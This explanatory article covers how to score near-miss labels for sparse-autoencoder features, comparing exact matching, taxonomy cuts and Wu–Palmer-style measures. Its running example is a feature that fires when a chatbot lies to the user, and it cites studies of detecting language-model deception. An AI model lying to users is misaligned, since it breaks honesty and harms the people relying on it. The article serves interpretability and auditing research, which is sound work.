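# Partial credit for near-miss feature labels: exact match, coarser categories and information-based semantic distance

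## What is a feature label, and what makes one nearly right?

Mechanistic interpretability studies which quantities inside a neural network carry which information, and what the network does with them. Much of the work is naming these quantities. For example, a researcher might notice that a number inside a language model rises whenever the text contains a misspelled word, and name it "typos". The number is a feature and the name is its label. Large models have far more features than people could look through, so language models now write most of the labels, and researchers need a way to score each label.

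Many bad labels are close to right. "Animal" is a poor label for a feature that is active only on pets, but a much better one than "tax law". How much a score should reflect that difference, if at all, depends on what people use the labels for. The choice matters most when someone searches the labels for signs that a model lies or manipulates.

### Features and how they get their labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count any scalar function of a network's inputs as a unit that a label can describe. This includes single neurons and directions in the space of activations, the numbers that a layer computes for a given input. But most single neurons are awkward to use as features because they are active in contexts that have little in common.

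A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual way around this. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of a very large dictionary. In the notation of Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $x$ is the vector of activations at one layer, $f$ is a much longer vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most of $f$ at zero, so that a given input typically leaves fewer than 1% of the entries non-zero. Each entry of $f$ is one feature. A dictionary usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 of them. One might be active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", another on "freind", "adress" and "recieve".

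This training doesn't attach words to a feature, so somebody has to look at what activates it and guess a label. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write and score labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. Most of the labels scored poorly, but a little over 1,000 neurons got one that scored at least 0.8.

Researchers now use the same loop, with cheaper scoring, for SAEs. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) first run a model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and record where each feature is active. For each feature, a language model called the explainer is then given 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens emphasized, and writes a label. For excerpts such as "want to quickly circle back"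 and "were forced to retreat", the label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Finally, a scorer, also a language model, uses the label to predict which of a set of other excerpts activate the feature. Writing labels for a million features this way costs about $200.

This procedure can produce near misses that are too narrow or too broad, depending on which excerpts the explainer sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the strongest activations, the labels were often specific but missed much of what else activated the feature. When they sampled evenly from weak to strong, some labels became too broad to mean much. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, came across overly broad labels by accident when they asked a language model to write new texts that would activate a given feature. Adding the machine-written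 label to the prompt made the texts less likely to work, which they attribute, from reading samples, to labels that are too general. They also point out that activating examples can't show how often a feature activates on text that fits its label. If every example is a harmful request, "harmful requests" looks like a perfect label, yet the feature may not activate on most harmful requests.

A label is best treated as a hypothesis, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the support for it accordingly. Support is weak if it consists of hand-picked activating examples. It is moderate if the label predicts which unseen texts activate the feature and which don't. It is stronger if the label distinguishes the feature from similar ones and holds up against hard negatives, which are texts chosen to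 look right while lacking the property, such as a short story for a feature that tracks lies.

### Two things a score can compare

One family of scores compares the proposed label with a reference label, the one that counts as correct. These scores need only the two labels, as text or as positions in a taxonomy, and no access to the network. The other family tests whether the proposed label predicts the feature's activations, without using a reference label. Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all published scores in this second family reduce to comparing two lists of numbers, one for how active the feature is on each input and one for the degree to which the labeled concept is present in that input.

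Comparing a label with a reference and testing it against activations can give different results. A proposed label may match the reference perfectly when both are wrong. Or it may predict activations well only because the sample doesn't separate two concepts. For example, if every lie in the test texts occurs inside a story, the label "fiction" will pick out the lies. The method used to score labels against activations can also be flawed. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports that, on one public collection of scoring runs, a rule that ignores the label and only counts how many tokens the test has marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models that read the label.

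### Where a reference label comes from

Comparison with a reference is only as good as the reference, and researchers get theirs from four quite different places.

The output neurons of a classifier are the easiest case. An image classifier has one output neuron for each category, trained to be active only on that category, so the category's name can serve as the label. Oikarinen and colleagues include these final-layer neurons among their test cases. However, the name describes what the neuron was supposed to learn, so a "wolf" neuron that responds to snow would have the wrong reference label. Output neurons are also the part of a network whose meaning was least in doubt.

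Annotated datasets can provide reference labels for features inside a model. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match SAE features from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, to concepts that people have marked in pictures. They then check the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. This check is valuable because a feature can go along with a concept in ordinary photographs without depending on it. But the check can't supply a concept that the annotators never marked. If a feature tracks such a concept, its best match is a neighboring one, and the reference label is itself a near miss.

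Synthetic features avoid the problem because their makers decide the meaning first. *FIND* (2023), a benchmark of functions with known descriptions, includes some that imitate a neuron. In these, a language model, Vicuna-13B, is instructed to rate how strongly an input relates to a chosen concept. The instruction is the reference label, and *FIND* reports how reliably Vicuna carries out each type of function. These are the most trustworthy reference labels, but features that come out of training may not have meanings as tidy as a one-line instruction.

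That leaves earlier machine-written labels, which are plentiful but by far the least reliable. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to name a feature directly from its direction in activation space. Another language model judged whether the results agreed with the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs SAE features. The best version agreed with Neuronpedia on 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. Before building those test sets, the researchers read through 200 randomly chosen features of one SAE for Google's Gemma 3 model. For 155 of them, the strongest activating examples showed no coherent pattern, so no label could have been right. Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the whole sample.

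Meng and colleagues responded by filtering strictly, and a spot check of 50 surviving pairs looked sound. They also say that agreement with these references does not establish that a label is correct. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the token that activates it most is always the word "forever". Their system proposed "forever", which is the better label but only a near miss when measured against the reference.

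A reference label is most trustworthy when somebody built or trained the unit to have a particular meaning. It is least trustworthy for most of the features relevant to a safety audit, such as one that tracks deception, because nobody designed them and a language model probably wrote the only label available.

### Five kinds of near miss

To judge whether a label is close, we need to know how concepts relate. The usual starting point is WordNet, a lexical database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links the sets to one another. One of these links, "is a kind of", arranges the nouns into a hierarchy (Miller 1995, *WordNet*). For example, a sugar maple is a maple, a maple is a tree, and a tree is a plant. In each pair, the broader concept is the hypernym and the narrower one is the hyponym. Concepts with the same immediate hypernym are siblings, or "coordinate terms" in WordNet's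 glossary, *wngloss*. A set of concepts arranged this way is a taxonomy, and its most general concept is the root.

A label can be too broad, meaning it is a hypernym of the reference label. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active on dogs and cats, for which the right label is "pet". "Animal" covers everything that activates the neuron, but it also covers monkeys, bears and flamingos. A label's extension is the set of inputs it applies to, and the extension of a label that is too broad contains the correct label's entire extension.

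The label "dog" is too narrow for the same neuron. Every dog activates the neuron, so a person who checks only pictures of dogs will find nothing wrong.

Siblings are harder to place. HyperDic, an online dictionary based on WordNet, lists both "lie, prevarication" and "fabrication, fiction, fable" as immediate hyponyms of *untruth*, so labelling a lie feature "fiction" is a sibling error. Lies and fiction share everything that goes with being an untruth, but a text can easily be one without being the other, and neither label is a vaguer or more cautious version of the other.

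The same entry lists "truth, true statement" as the opposite of "untruth". Opposites tend to feel close because they concern the same question and turn up in the same conversations, but a label that is the opposite of the right one gets the feature exactly backwards. Miller treats antonymy as a relation separate from the hierarchy. A taxonomy alone can't distinguish two opposites under a common hypernym from any other pair of siblings.

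The last kind is a label associated with the reference but not above, below or beside it in the taxonomy. To find features connected with deception, *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a study of lying by language models, searched existing labels for words like "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood". Two of the features that kept coming up were labeled "political lies" and "secrecy in relationships". Political lies are a kind of lie. Secrecy often accompanies lying, but a person can keep a secret without saying anything false.

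Real labels do not always fit just one of these classes. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, and whose label was simply "belt". That label is too broad as a description of which words appear, since "belt" occurs in many other phrases, and it is only an association as a description of meaning, since the idiom has nothing to do with clothing.

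### A small invented tree

The worked example uses the small, invented taxonomy below. The number after each concept is the probability that a randomly drawn communication falls under that concept or any concept below it. These probabilities are also invented, and are powers of two to keep the arithmetic easy.

```
communication (1)
├── untruth (1/4)
│   ├── intentional untruth (1/8)
│   │   ├── lie told to the user (1/64)   <- correct label
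│   │   └── fiction (1/16)
│   └── honest mistake (1/8)
└── true statement (1/2)
    └── news report (1/8)
```

The children of a concept need not cover all of it. True statements and untruths together make up three quarters of all communication, and the rest, such as questions and greetings, is neither. Likewise, some intentional untruths, such as lies told to someone else, are neither fiction nor lies told to the user. Fiction is four times as common as lies told to the user.

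Suppose a feature in a chatbot's network is active when the chatbot lies to the user. The correct label is "lie told to the user". "Intentional untruth" and "untruth" are too broad. "Lie told to the user about a price" is too narrow and would sit one level below the tree as drawn. "Fiction" is the sibling of the correct label. "True statement" is the opposite of the broader concept "untruth", and "lie detector" is only associated with lying and has no place in the tree.

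Like any taxonomy, this tree depends on its author's choices. WordNet puts lies and fiction directly under "untruth", while this tree has an extra level that separates intentional untruths from honest mistakes. Someone could also object that fiction should not count as untruth, because a novelist asserts nothing. Different choices can change the distance between a reference label and a proposed label even when the labels stay the same.

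The pair in the example is also hard to tell apart in practice. Researchers who want to test a deception detector often give a model a made-up scenario that encourages deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this makes it unclear whether the model is really trying to deceive or only playing a deceptive character. An explainer that sees a few dozen excerpts from such scenarios could reasonably write "fiction".

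The explainer's label is "fiction", and the reference label is "lie told to the user". Both describe text that departs from the truth on purpose, but "fiction" leaves out that a real person is meant to believe it. That is what an auditor would most want to know, and a search of the labels for "lie" or "deception" would miss the feature. It is not obvious whether "fiction" should score close to "untruth", which is vaguer but correct, or close to "news report", which is wrong.

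## What do exact matching and coarser categories each count as correct?

The simplest scoring methods give a label one point or none. Exact matching gives the point only if the proposed label is the same as the reference label, so "fiction" gets nothing for the lie feature. Scoring with coarser categories first replaces both labels with broader ones, so "fiction" may get the full point.

### The case for exact matching

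Suppose a method labels $N$ features, and feature $i$ has the proposed label $p_i$ and the reference label $r_i$. The method's exact-match score, also called flat accuracy, is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[p_i = r_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it isn't.

Anyone who has the two lists of labels can check the exact-match score by hand. The score needs no measure of similarity, so researchers can't argue about which measure to use or pick the one that makes their method look best. It also gives no credit for any confusion, including harmful ones. For an auditor who searches the labels for "lie", "fiction" is as useless as "tax law", and both get zero.

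The lost detail may not matter much for comparing methods, at least when the test is large. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes an image recognition competition that measured error in three ways. The first two checked whether a classifier's top guess was right and whether any of its top five was. The third gave a larger penalty the higher up the hierarchy one had to go to find a category covering both the guess and the right answer. The paper reports that all three measures ranked the algorithms in the same order. But the competition had 1,000 categories and a huge number of images, and tests of feature labels can be far smaller. In the sample that Meng and colleagues read through, only 23 of 200 features had an accurate label. With so few exact matches, chance could change which of two labeling methods ranks higher.

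Another argument for exact matching is that a label is meant to distinguish a concept from its siblings. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) gives the example of a neuron that is active on golden retrievers but has the proposed label "pembroke", another breed of dog. The method takes its hard negatives from sibling concepts, so a label scores well only if the neuron activates more strongly for that concept than for its siblings. This is a test on activations, but like exact matching, it gives credit only for the right breed.

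Exact matching needs a fixed list of allowed labels. If labels are free text, somebody has to decide whether "lie told to the user" and "deliberately misleading the user" are the same label.

### What exact matching hides

A score of zero doesn't show what kind of mistake was made. *H²EDL* (2026), which introduces an image classifier that uses a hierarchy, gives the example of skin images, where flat scoring treats mistaking one type of mole for another the same as calling a melanoma benign. Flat accuracy also doesn't show the effect of the hierarchy. On a collection of aircraft photographs, the new classifier had practically the same accuracy as an ordinary one, but 46.2% of its wrong answers still named the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% of the ordinary classifier's.

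Feature labels have the same problem, and La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, give an idea of its size. They labeled the same 512 neurons twice and compared the results. The neurons were in the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, an image network trained to recognize types of places. Each label was a logical formula with at most three concepts, such as "(cat AND white) OR dog". An algorithm searched for the formula whose concepts best overlapped with the parts of the images where the neuron was active. To locate the concepts, it used people's markings for one set of labels and a segmentation model, which assigns a concept to every pixel, for the other. Both sets used the same list of concept names.

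La Rosa and Gilpin split each neuron's activations into five ranges and labeled each range separately. The table shows how many concepts the two sets of labels had in common, and how well each set fitted the activations. Fit is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of these is true.

| Activation range | Concepts in common | IoU with human annotations | IoU with model annotations |
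|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 86% | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 82% | 0.102 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 70% | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 5 (highest) | 56% | 0.070 | 0.079 |

The high agreement in the lowest range is weaker evidence than it appears. When no concept matches the neurons' weak activations, the search tends to settle on the same default formula for many of them, and the two sets of defaults differed by only one concept ("building" in one, "person" in the other). The highest range is more interesting, because strong activations tend to go with specific objects. Almost half of the concepts differ there, but the two sets of labels fit the activations about equally well, and neither fits closely.

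Exact matching counts all of these differences as errors, and some of them are. For example, the segmentation model often mistook vertical tanks for arcade machines. But one neuron was labeled "CD player" based on the human annotations and "video player" based on the model's. The two labels probably describe the same object, and "media player" would have covered both.

To find out how many disagreements were of this sort, La Rosa and Gilpin used WordNet. They matched each concept to a WordNet entry, correcting five matches by hand, and listed the concepts that appeared in the labels from human annotations but not in those from model annotations. Two concepts counted as the same if they shared a synonym, and the order of terms in a formula didn't matter. For each missing concept, they followed the chain of hypernyms upward until it met the chain of a concept in the other label. Because any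 two nouns eventually share a hypernym, even if it is only "entity", they excluded about forty hypernyms as too general, including "object", "device", "structure" and "piece of furniture". If they found an acceptable hypernym, they replaced the narrower concepts with it throughout the dataset, recomputed the labels and looked for further disagreements. After three rounds, the original 150 concepts had been reduced to 101.

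This reconciled only 4% of all concepts. For another 8%, WordNet had no acceptable hypernym, but the two concepts appeared together in more than three quarters of the images that activated the explanation. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute both groups, 12% of concepts, to differences in granularity. A further 17% appeared with their counterpart in more than half of the images, and 19% did so less often or never.

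The 4% is the best estimate of what coarser categories could repair, and it is small compared with the rest. It is probably a little low, because WordNet has gaps. For example, La Rosa and Gilpin could not unify "cushion" and "pillow" this way. Co-occurrence is a much weaker sign of a near miss, because the 8% includes both "mountain" and "hill", which are close in meaning, and "traffic light" and "road", which just appear in the same pictures.

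### Depth collapsing step by step

La Rosa and Gilpin went up the hierarchy only as far as each disagreement required. Depth collapsing is cruder and moves every label to the same level:

1. Find the proposed label and the reference label in the taxonomy.
2. Choose a depth $k$ for the cut, counting the root as depth 0.
3. Replace each label with its ancestor at depth $k$. A label that is already at depth $k$ stays as it is.
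4. Give one point if the two results are the same, and none if they differ.

In the invented tree, "untruth" and "true statement" are at depth 1, "intentional untruth", "honest mistake" and "news report" are at depth 2, and "lie told to the user" and "fiction" are at depth 3. The table shows what each label would score if the reference label were "lie told to the user".

| Proposed label | Exact match | Cut at depth 3 | Cut at depth 2 | Cut at depth 1 |
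|---|---|---|---|---|
| lie told to the user | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| lie told to the user about a price | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fiction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| intentional untruth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| honest mistake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| untruth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| news report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut at depth 3, the only inexact label that counts as correct is the one that is too narrow. At depth 2, "lie told to the user" and "fiction" both become "intentional untruth", so "fiction" also counts as correct for the lie feature. At depth 1, "honest mistake" and "untruth" count as correct too.

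The steps above don't cover labels higher than the cut, such as "untruth", which has no ancestor at depth 2. The table uses the simplest extra rule, which is to leave such labels unchanged, so "untruth" fails to match "intentional untruth". Oddly, scoring at depth 2 then counts "fiction" as correct and "untruth" as wrong, although every lie is an untruth and no lie to the user is fiction.

A more generous rule would accept any label that is an ancestor of the reference. That fixes the scoring of "untruth", but it also makes "communication" a correct label for every feature in the tree. The scorer could instead mark every label above the cut as wrong, but then a feature that tracks untruths in general could never get a correct label. Leaving features like this out of the average avoids that problem, but then the broad features go untested. None of these rules is clearly best, and a score after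 collapsing means little unless the researchers state which one they used.

### Why collapsing never lowers the score

For labels at or below the cut, collapsing can raise a method's accuracy or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. To see why, write $a_k(x)$ for the ancestor of label $x$ at depth $k$. The accuracy after collapsing is

$$\text{Acc}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_k(p_i) = a_k(r_i)]$$

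If $p_i = r_i$, then $a_k(p_i) = a_k(r_i)$, because the same label always has the same ancestor at depth $k$. So every feature that earns a point under exact matching still earns it after collapsing, and $\text{Acc}_k \geq \text{Acc}$.

The same reasoning applies when the cut moves further up. If $j$ is a smaller depth than $k$, a label's ancestor at depth $j$ is also the ancestor at depth $j$ of $a_k(x)$. Two labels that match at depth $k$ therefore match at depth $j$ too, which gives

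$$\text{Acc} \leq \text{Acc}_k \leq \text{Acc}_j \leq \text{Acc}_0 = 1$$

At the root, every label is correct.

The argument holds whenever each label always collapses to the same concept, so it also holds for labels above the cut if the scorer keeps them unchanged. It can fail if the scorer marks those labels wrong or excludes them, because a correct label may then get no credit or drop out of the average.

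A rise in accuracy after collapsing is thus no evidence that the labels were nearly right. Some rise is to be expected even from labels that have nothing to do with the features. Suppose somebody shuffles the proposed labels at random. If $P(c)$ is the share of proposed labels that are $c$, and $R(c)$ is the share of reference labels that are $c$, the expected accuracy of the shuffled labels is

$$\text{Chance} = \sum_c P(c)\,R(c)$$

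Merging two labels $c$ and $d$ replaces two terms of this sum with

$$\big(P(c)+P(d)\big)\big(R(c)+R(d)\big) = P(c)R(c) + P(d)R(d) + P(c)R(d) + P(d)R(c)$$

The last two terms are new and can't be negative, so chance agreement goes up whenever at least one of them is above zero.

Suppose "lie told to the user", "fiction", "honest mistake" and "news report" from the invented tree are each the correct label for a quarter of the features. If the proposed labels are the correct ones randomly shuffled, they will match 25% of the time on average under exact matching. After a cut at depth 2, half of both the correct and the proposed labels become "intentional untruth", and chance agreement rises to $\tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{16}$, or 37.5%. After a cut at depth 1, three quarters become "untruth", and chance agreement is $\tfrac9{16} + \tfrac1{16}$, or 62.5%, so a labeling method that scores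 65% at this depth is only 2.5 percentage points above chance.

Work on word sense disambiguation has shown this in practice. The task is to decide which sense of a word a text uses, such as the river bank or the bank that lends money. WordNet's senses are so fine that the best systems had reached only about 65% accuracy. Navigli, Litkowski and Hargraves (2007), in *SemEval-2007 Task 07*, ran a competition with coarser senses, made by mapping WordNet's senses to the main entries of an Oxford dictionary. This merges senses by dictionary entry rather than by hypernym, but the arithmetic is the same. The winning system scored 82.5%.

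The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the texts were different, but most of the apparent progress seems to have come from the easier test. Merging senses cut the average number per word from 6.18 to 3.06, and about 30% of the test words had only one sense left, so systems could not get them wrong. Picking senses at random scored 52.43%, and always picking the sense that WordNet lists first, which is usually the most common, scored 78.89%. The winning system beat this second baseline by less than four points. Navigli and colleagues say the best systems beat it by about as much as in the earlier, fine-grained competition.

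Even so, merging did some good. In the earlier competition, human annotators agreed on only 72.5% of the fine senses, whereas Navigli and colleagues measured 93.8% agreement on the coarse ones. If people can't reliably tell two labels apart, a score that depends on the difference is mostly noise, so it makes sense to merge them. However, human agreement can't be used to decide how much to merge, because it rises with every merge.

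People who rate labels don't reliably object to broad ones. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 participants to rate labels for a network that identifies bird species. One of the methods had put "bird" in every label. Its labels got 3.22 out of 5 for having the right level of detail, almost the same as the 3.27 for labels that named species, colors and body parts, even though the active regions were often just heads or wings. Participants rated the "bird" labels much lower than the detailed ones only when asked how much the labels revealed about what the network had learned (2.59 versus 4.30). La Rosa and Gilpin suspect that non-experts are reluctant to give the lowest mark to a label that is only slightly too general.

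### Where to make the cut

Concepts at the same depth in WordNet differ in how general they are, although depth collapsing assumes they are about equal. *BREEDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks that group ImageNet's categories into broader ones, reports that WordNet's subtree for "dog" is 25 times larger than its subtree for "cat". The lexicographers covered dogs in far more detail, so a concept's depth partly reflects how much detail they gave that part of the hierarchy. Cutting the hierarchy at one depth might therefore count as correct a confusion between two dog breeds in one branch and a confusion between two quite different animals in another.

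*BREEDS* lists two further problems. Some WordNet categories are abstract, such as "covering", which includes both umbrellas and roofs. A concept can also have several hypernyms, so it may have more than one ancestor at the chosen depth. In that case, the proof above applies only if the scorer chooses one of them.

Such accidents can change which labels count as correct in the invented tree. If its author had left out "intentional untruth", as WordNet does, "lie told to the user" and "fiction" would both sit at depth 2, directly under "untruth". A cut at depth 2 would then separate them, and "fiction" would go from correct to wrong even though neither label's meaning had changed.

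*BREEDS* addressed this by rebuilding the WordNet hierarchy by hand. The researchers deleted categories such as "covering", gave every concept a single parent, and moved concepts of similar generality, such as "dog", "cat" and "flower", to the same depth. To check the result, they showed crowd workers two unnamed groups of images and asked them to sort new images into those groups. The workers did better with groups from the rebuilt hierarchy than with groups made from WordNet directly, which is good evidence that the new categories suit pictures. But the researchers grouped things by how they look, and there is no such obvious principle for grouping features that track lies or manipulation.

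The scorer can also choose the categories directly, without requiring them to be at equal depth. They pick a set of concepts, none of which is an ancestor of another, and collapse each label to the one that covers it. Accuracy still can't fall for any label that one of the categories covers, because the proof doesn't depend on equal depth. In the invented tree, someone who cares about deception could choose "lie told to the user", "fiction", "honest mistake" and "true statement", plus a category for the remaining intentional untruths. "News report" would then be a correct label for a "true statement" feature, but "fiction" would still be wrong for the lie feature.

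This kind of cut puts the detail where it's needed and makes the choice of categories visible. But a researcher who has already seen the labels could choose categories that make a method's mistakes count as correct. The categories should therefore be fixed in advance, ideally by whoever will use the labels. Both types of cut also have the weakness of giving a near miss either full credit or none. In a tree, two labels match after a cut at depth $k$ exactly when their lowest common ancestor (LCA), the most specific concept that covers both, is at depth $k$ or deeper. Measures such as Wu–Palmer similarity instead use the depth of the LCA to give graded credit.

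### Coarser concepts as labels in their own right

Interpretability researchers have mostly used broad concepts as labels in their own right, not to give credit for wrong labels. For example, "pet" is the right label for a neuron that is active on dogs and cats. A method limited to narrower labels could only produce "dog" or "cat", which are both near misses.

Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, deal with this by passing annotations up the hierarchy. They start from images in which people have marked objects, and link each object label to WordNet. The region for a broader concept is the union of the regions for everything under it, so pixels marked "cat" or "dog" also count as "animal". This turned 672 object labels into 1,177 concepts. When they used IoU to match the concepts to neurons in AlexNet, an older image network, the added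 concepts made up more than half of those that matched, even with a low threshold for a match.

Unlike depth collapsing, this doesn't make broad labels correct by default. "Animal" is compared with "cat" and "dog", and its IoU falls for every animal that leaves the neuron inactive. The best-scoring level does depend on the measure. For one unit in ResNet-18, the best concept by IoU was "house" at 0.098, followed by "shelter" and "building". Massidda and Bacciu also tried measuring only the share of a concept's region that activates the neuron, and the top concepts for the same unit became "bandstand", "pavilion" and "shed". Both lists fit the images that activate the unit most, but exact matching would give zero if the reference label came from one list and the proposed label from the other. Passing annotations upward also can't fill gaps in the original annotations, so an "animal" region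 made from cats and dogs leaves out any animal that nobody marked.

In *HINT*, Wang, Lee and Qi (2022) tied single neurons to several levels of the WordNet hierarchy at once. For each concept in the hierarchy, they trained a simple classifier to recognize it from a layer's activations. Then they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the classifier, alone and in combination with others. The networks were trained only on narrow categories, such as "husky" and "Persian cat", but broader concepts could be recovered from their inner layers. In VGG19, another image network, a classifier for "mammal" had an F1 score of 0.04 in an early layer and about 0.8 in a late one (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

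Neuron 445 in that late layer contributed more than any other to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and it also contributed to "canine". It's not clear which of these should be its reference label. Exact matching would accept one and reject the other four, although each category contains the next. A cut at the level of "animal" would accept all five, but also "bird".

A neuron can also contribute to a concept without representing it. Wang and colleagues list the ten neurons that contribute most to each concept, so every list has ten entries even if fewer neurons belong on it. Another neuron in the same layer, number 199, contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the "bird" classifier responded to the wheels of cars. No cut would describe that neuron well, because a category that covers both birds and cars covers almost everything.

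Broad categories cause the fewest problems when the question is also broad. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) groups the neurons of image networks into parent categories to give an overview of what each layer has learned. The most common category in one version of ResNet50 was "dog", with over 146 of 2,048 neurons. Labeling some of these neurons with the wrong breed would not change the count.

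## How do path and ancestor measures grade a near miss?

Path and ancestor measures give a near miss partial credit based only on the positions of the proposed label, the reference label and their lowest common ancestor (LCA) in the taxonomy. If the reference label is "lie told to the user", the usual measures all score "fiction" above "news report". They differ in how they rank "fiction" against labels that are correct but vague, such as "untruth".

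### Path length and depth

The simplest measure counts the links between two concepts. Yang and Yin (2022), in *Evaluation of Taxonomic and Neural Embedding Methods for Calculating Semantic Similarity*, trace the idea to Quillian's model of human semantic memory from the 1960s. Rada and colleagues applied it to a medical taxonomy in 1989. On a tree, the shortest path runs from one label up to the LCA and down to the other label. If $\text{dep}(x)$ is the number of links between $x$ and the root, the path length between a proposed label $p$ and a reference label $r$ is

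$$d(p,r) = \text{dep}(p) + \text{dep}(r) - 2\,\text{dep}(\text{LCA})$$

"Fiction" and "lie told to the user" are both at depth 3, and their lowest common ancestor (LCA), "intentional untruth", is at depth 2, so the path between them is 2 edges long.

Leacock–Chodorow similarity turns this distance into a similarity score:

$$\text{LC}(p,r) = -\log\frac{d(p,r)}{2D}$$

Here $D$ is the greatest depth in the taxonomy, which Leacock and Chodorow took to be 16 for WordNet. The logarithm changes the spacing of the scores, but the measure still ranks labels exactly as path length does. It needs a special rule for exact matches because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

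Wu–Palmer similarity also takes depth into account:

$$\text{WP}(p,r) = \frac{2\,\text{dep}(\text{LCA})}{\text{dep}(p)+\text{dep}(r)} = 1 - \frac{d(p,r)}{\text{dep}(p)+\text{dep}(r)}$$

In the second form, which Yang and Yin derive, Wu–Palmer is 1 minus the ratio of path length to the two labels' combined depth. A path of two links therefore lowers the score less near the bottom of a taxonomy, where concepts are more specific and siblings tend to have more in common.

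Researchers in hierarchical classification, which sorts items into categories that form a taxonomy, often use LCA height instead. This is the number of levels between the bottom of the tree and the LCA. A scorer would have to collapse that many levels before the two labels matched. Counting from the bottom works well if every label is there, but feature labels can be anywhere in the tree, so the table below shows levels counted up from the reference label.

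| Proposed label | Path length | LCA height | Wu–Palmer, root at depth 0 | Wu–Palmer, root at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lie told to the user | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| lie told to the user about a price | 1 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| intentional untruth | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| fiction | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| untruth | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| honest mistake | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| communication | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.40 |
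| true statement | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| news report | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.29 |

These scores are only an illustration, but the position of "fiction" doesn't depend on this particular tree. LCA height always ties a sibling with the reference label's parent, and path length always ties it with the grandparent. Wu–Palmer always puts it between the two. For a reference label at depth $n$, the parent scores $\frac{2(n-1)}{2n-1}$, a sibling scores $\frac{n-1}{n}$, and the grandparent scores $\frac{n-2}{n-1}$. A wrong sibling therefore scores higher than a correct label two levels up, which seems the wrong way round for an audit. Someone who reads "untruth" might look at the feature more closely, but would probably move on if the label were "fiction".

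The Wu–Palmer score for a sibling rises with depth, from 0.67 at depth 3 to 0.90 at depth 10, so confusing two siblings deep in a taxonomy earns nearly full credit.

The last column shows the effect of counting the root as depth 1 rather than 0. Two labels that share only the root then still have one level in common, which raises the score for "news report" from 0 to 0.29. The score for "communication", which would be true of every feature in the tree, also rises, to 0.40. Wu–Palmer scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state how they counted the root.

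Adjusting for depth may not be an improvement. Yang and Yin compared similarity measures with people's ratings of word pairs and concluded that plain path length works well without such adjustments. But rating two words as similar is different from accepting one as a label for the other. People might well find "lie" and "fiction" similar and still think "fiction" is a bad name for a lie feature.

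Opposites are also a problem. By path length, "true statement" is closer to the reference than "news report" is, only because it is higher in the tree. Sussna's 1993 scheme, which Yang and Yin also describe, includes links between opposites. It weights these links at 2.5, compared with 1 to 2 for a link between a concept and its hypernym, so opposites still come out fairly close.

### Overlap of ancestors

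Another approach treats a label as a claim about every level above it. A feature labeled "fiction" is also, by implication, labeled "intentional untruth" and "untruth", and both of these are right for the lie feature. Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification*, describe how researchers turn this idea into a hierarchical version of precision and recall. Let $A(x)$ be the set that contains $x$ and all its ancestors, leaving out the root. Then

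$$P_H = \frac{|A(p)\cap A(r)|}{|A(p)|}, \qquad R_H = \frac{|A(p)\cap A(r)|}{|A(r)|}, \qquad F_H = \frac{2P_H R_H}{P_H+R_H}$$

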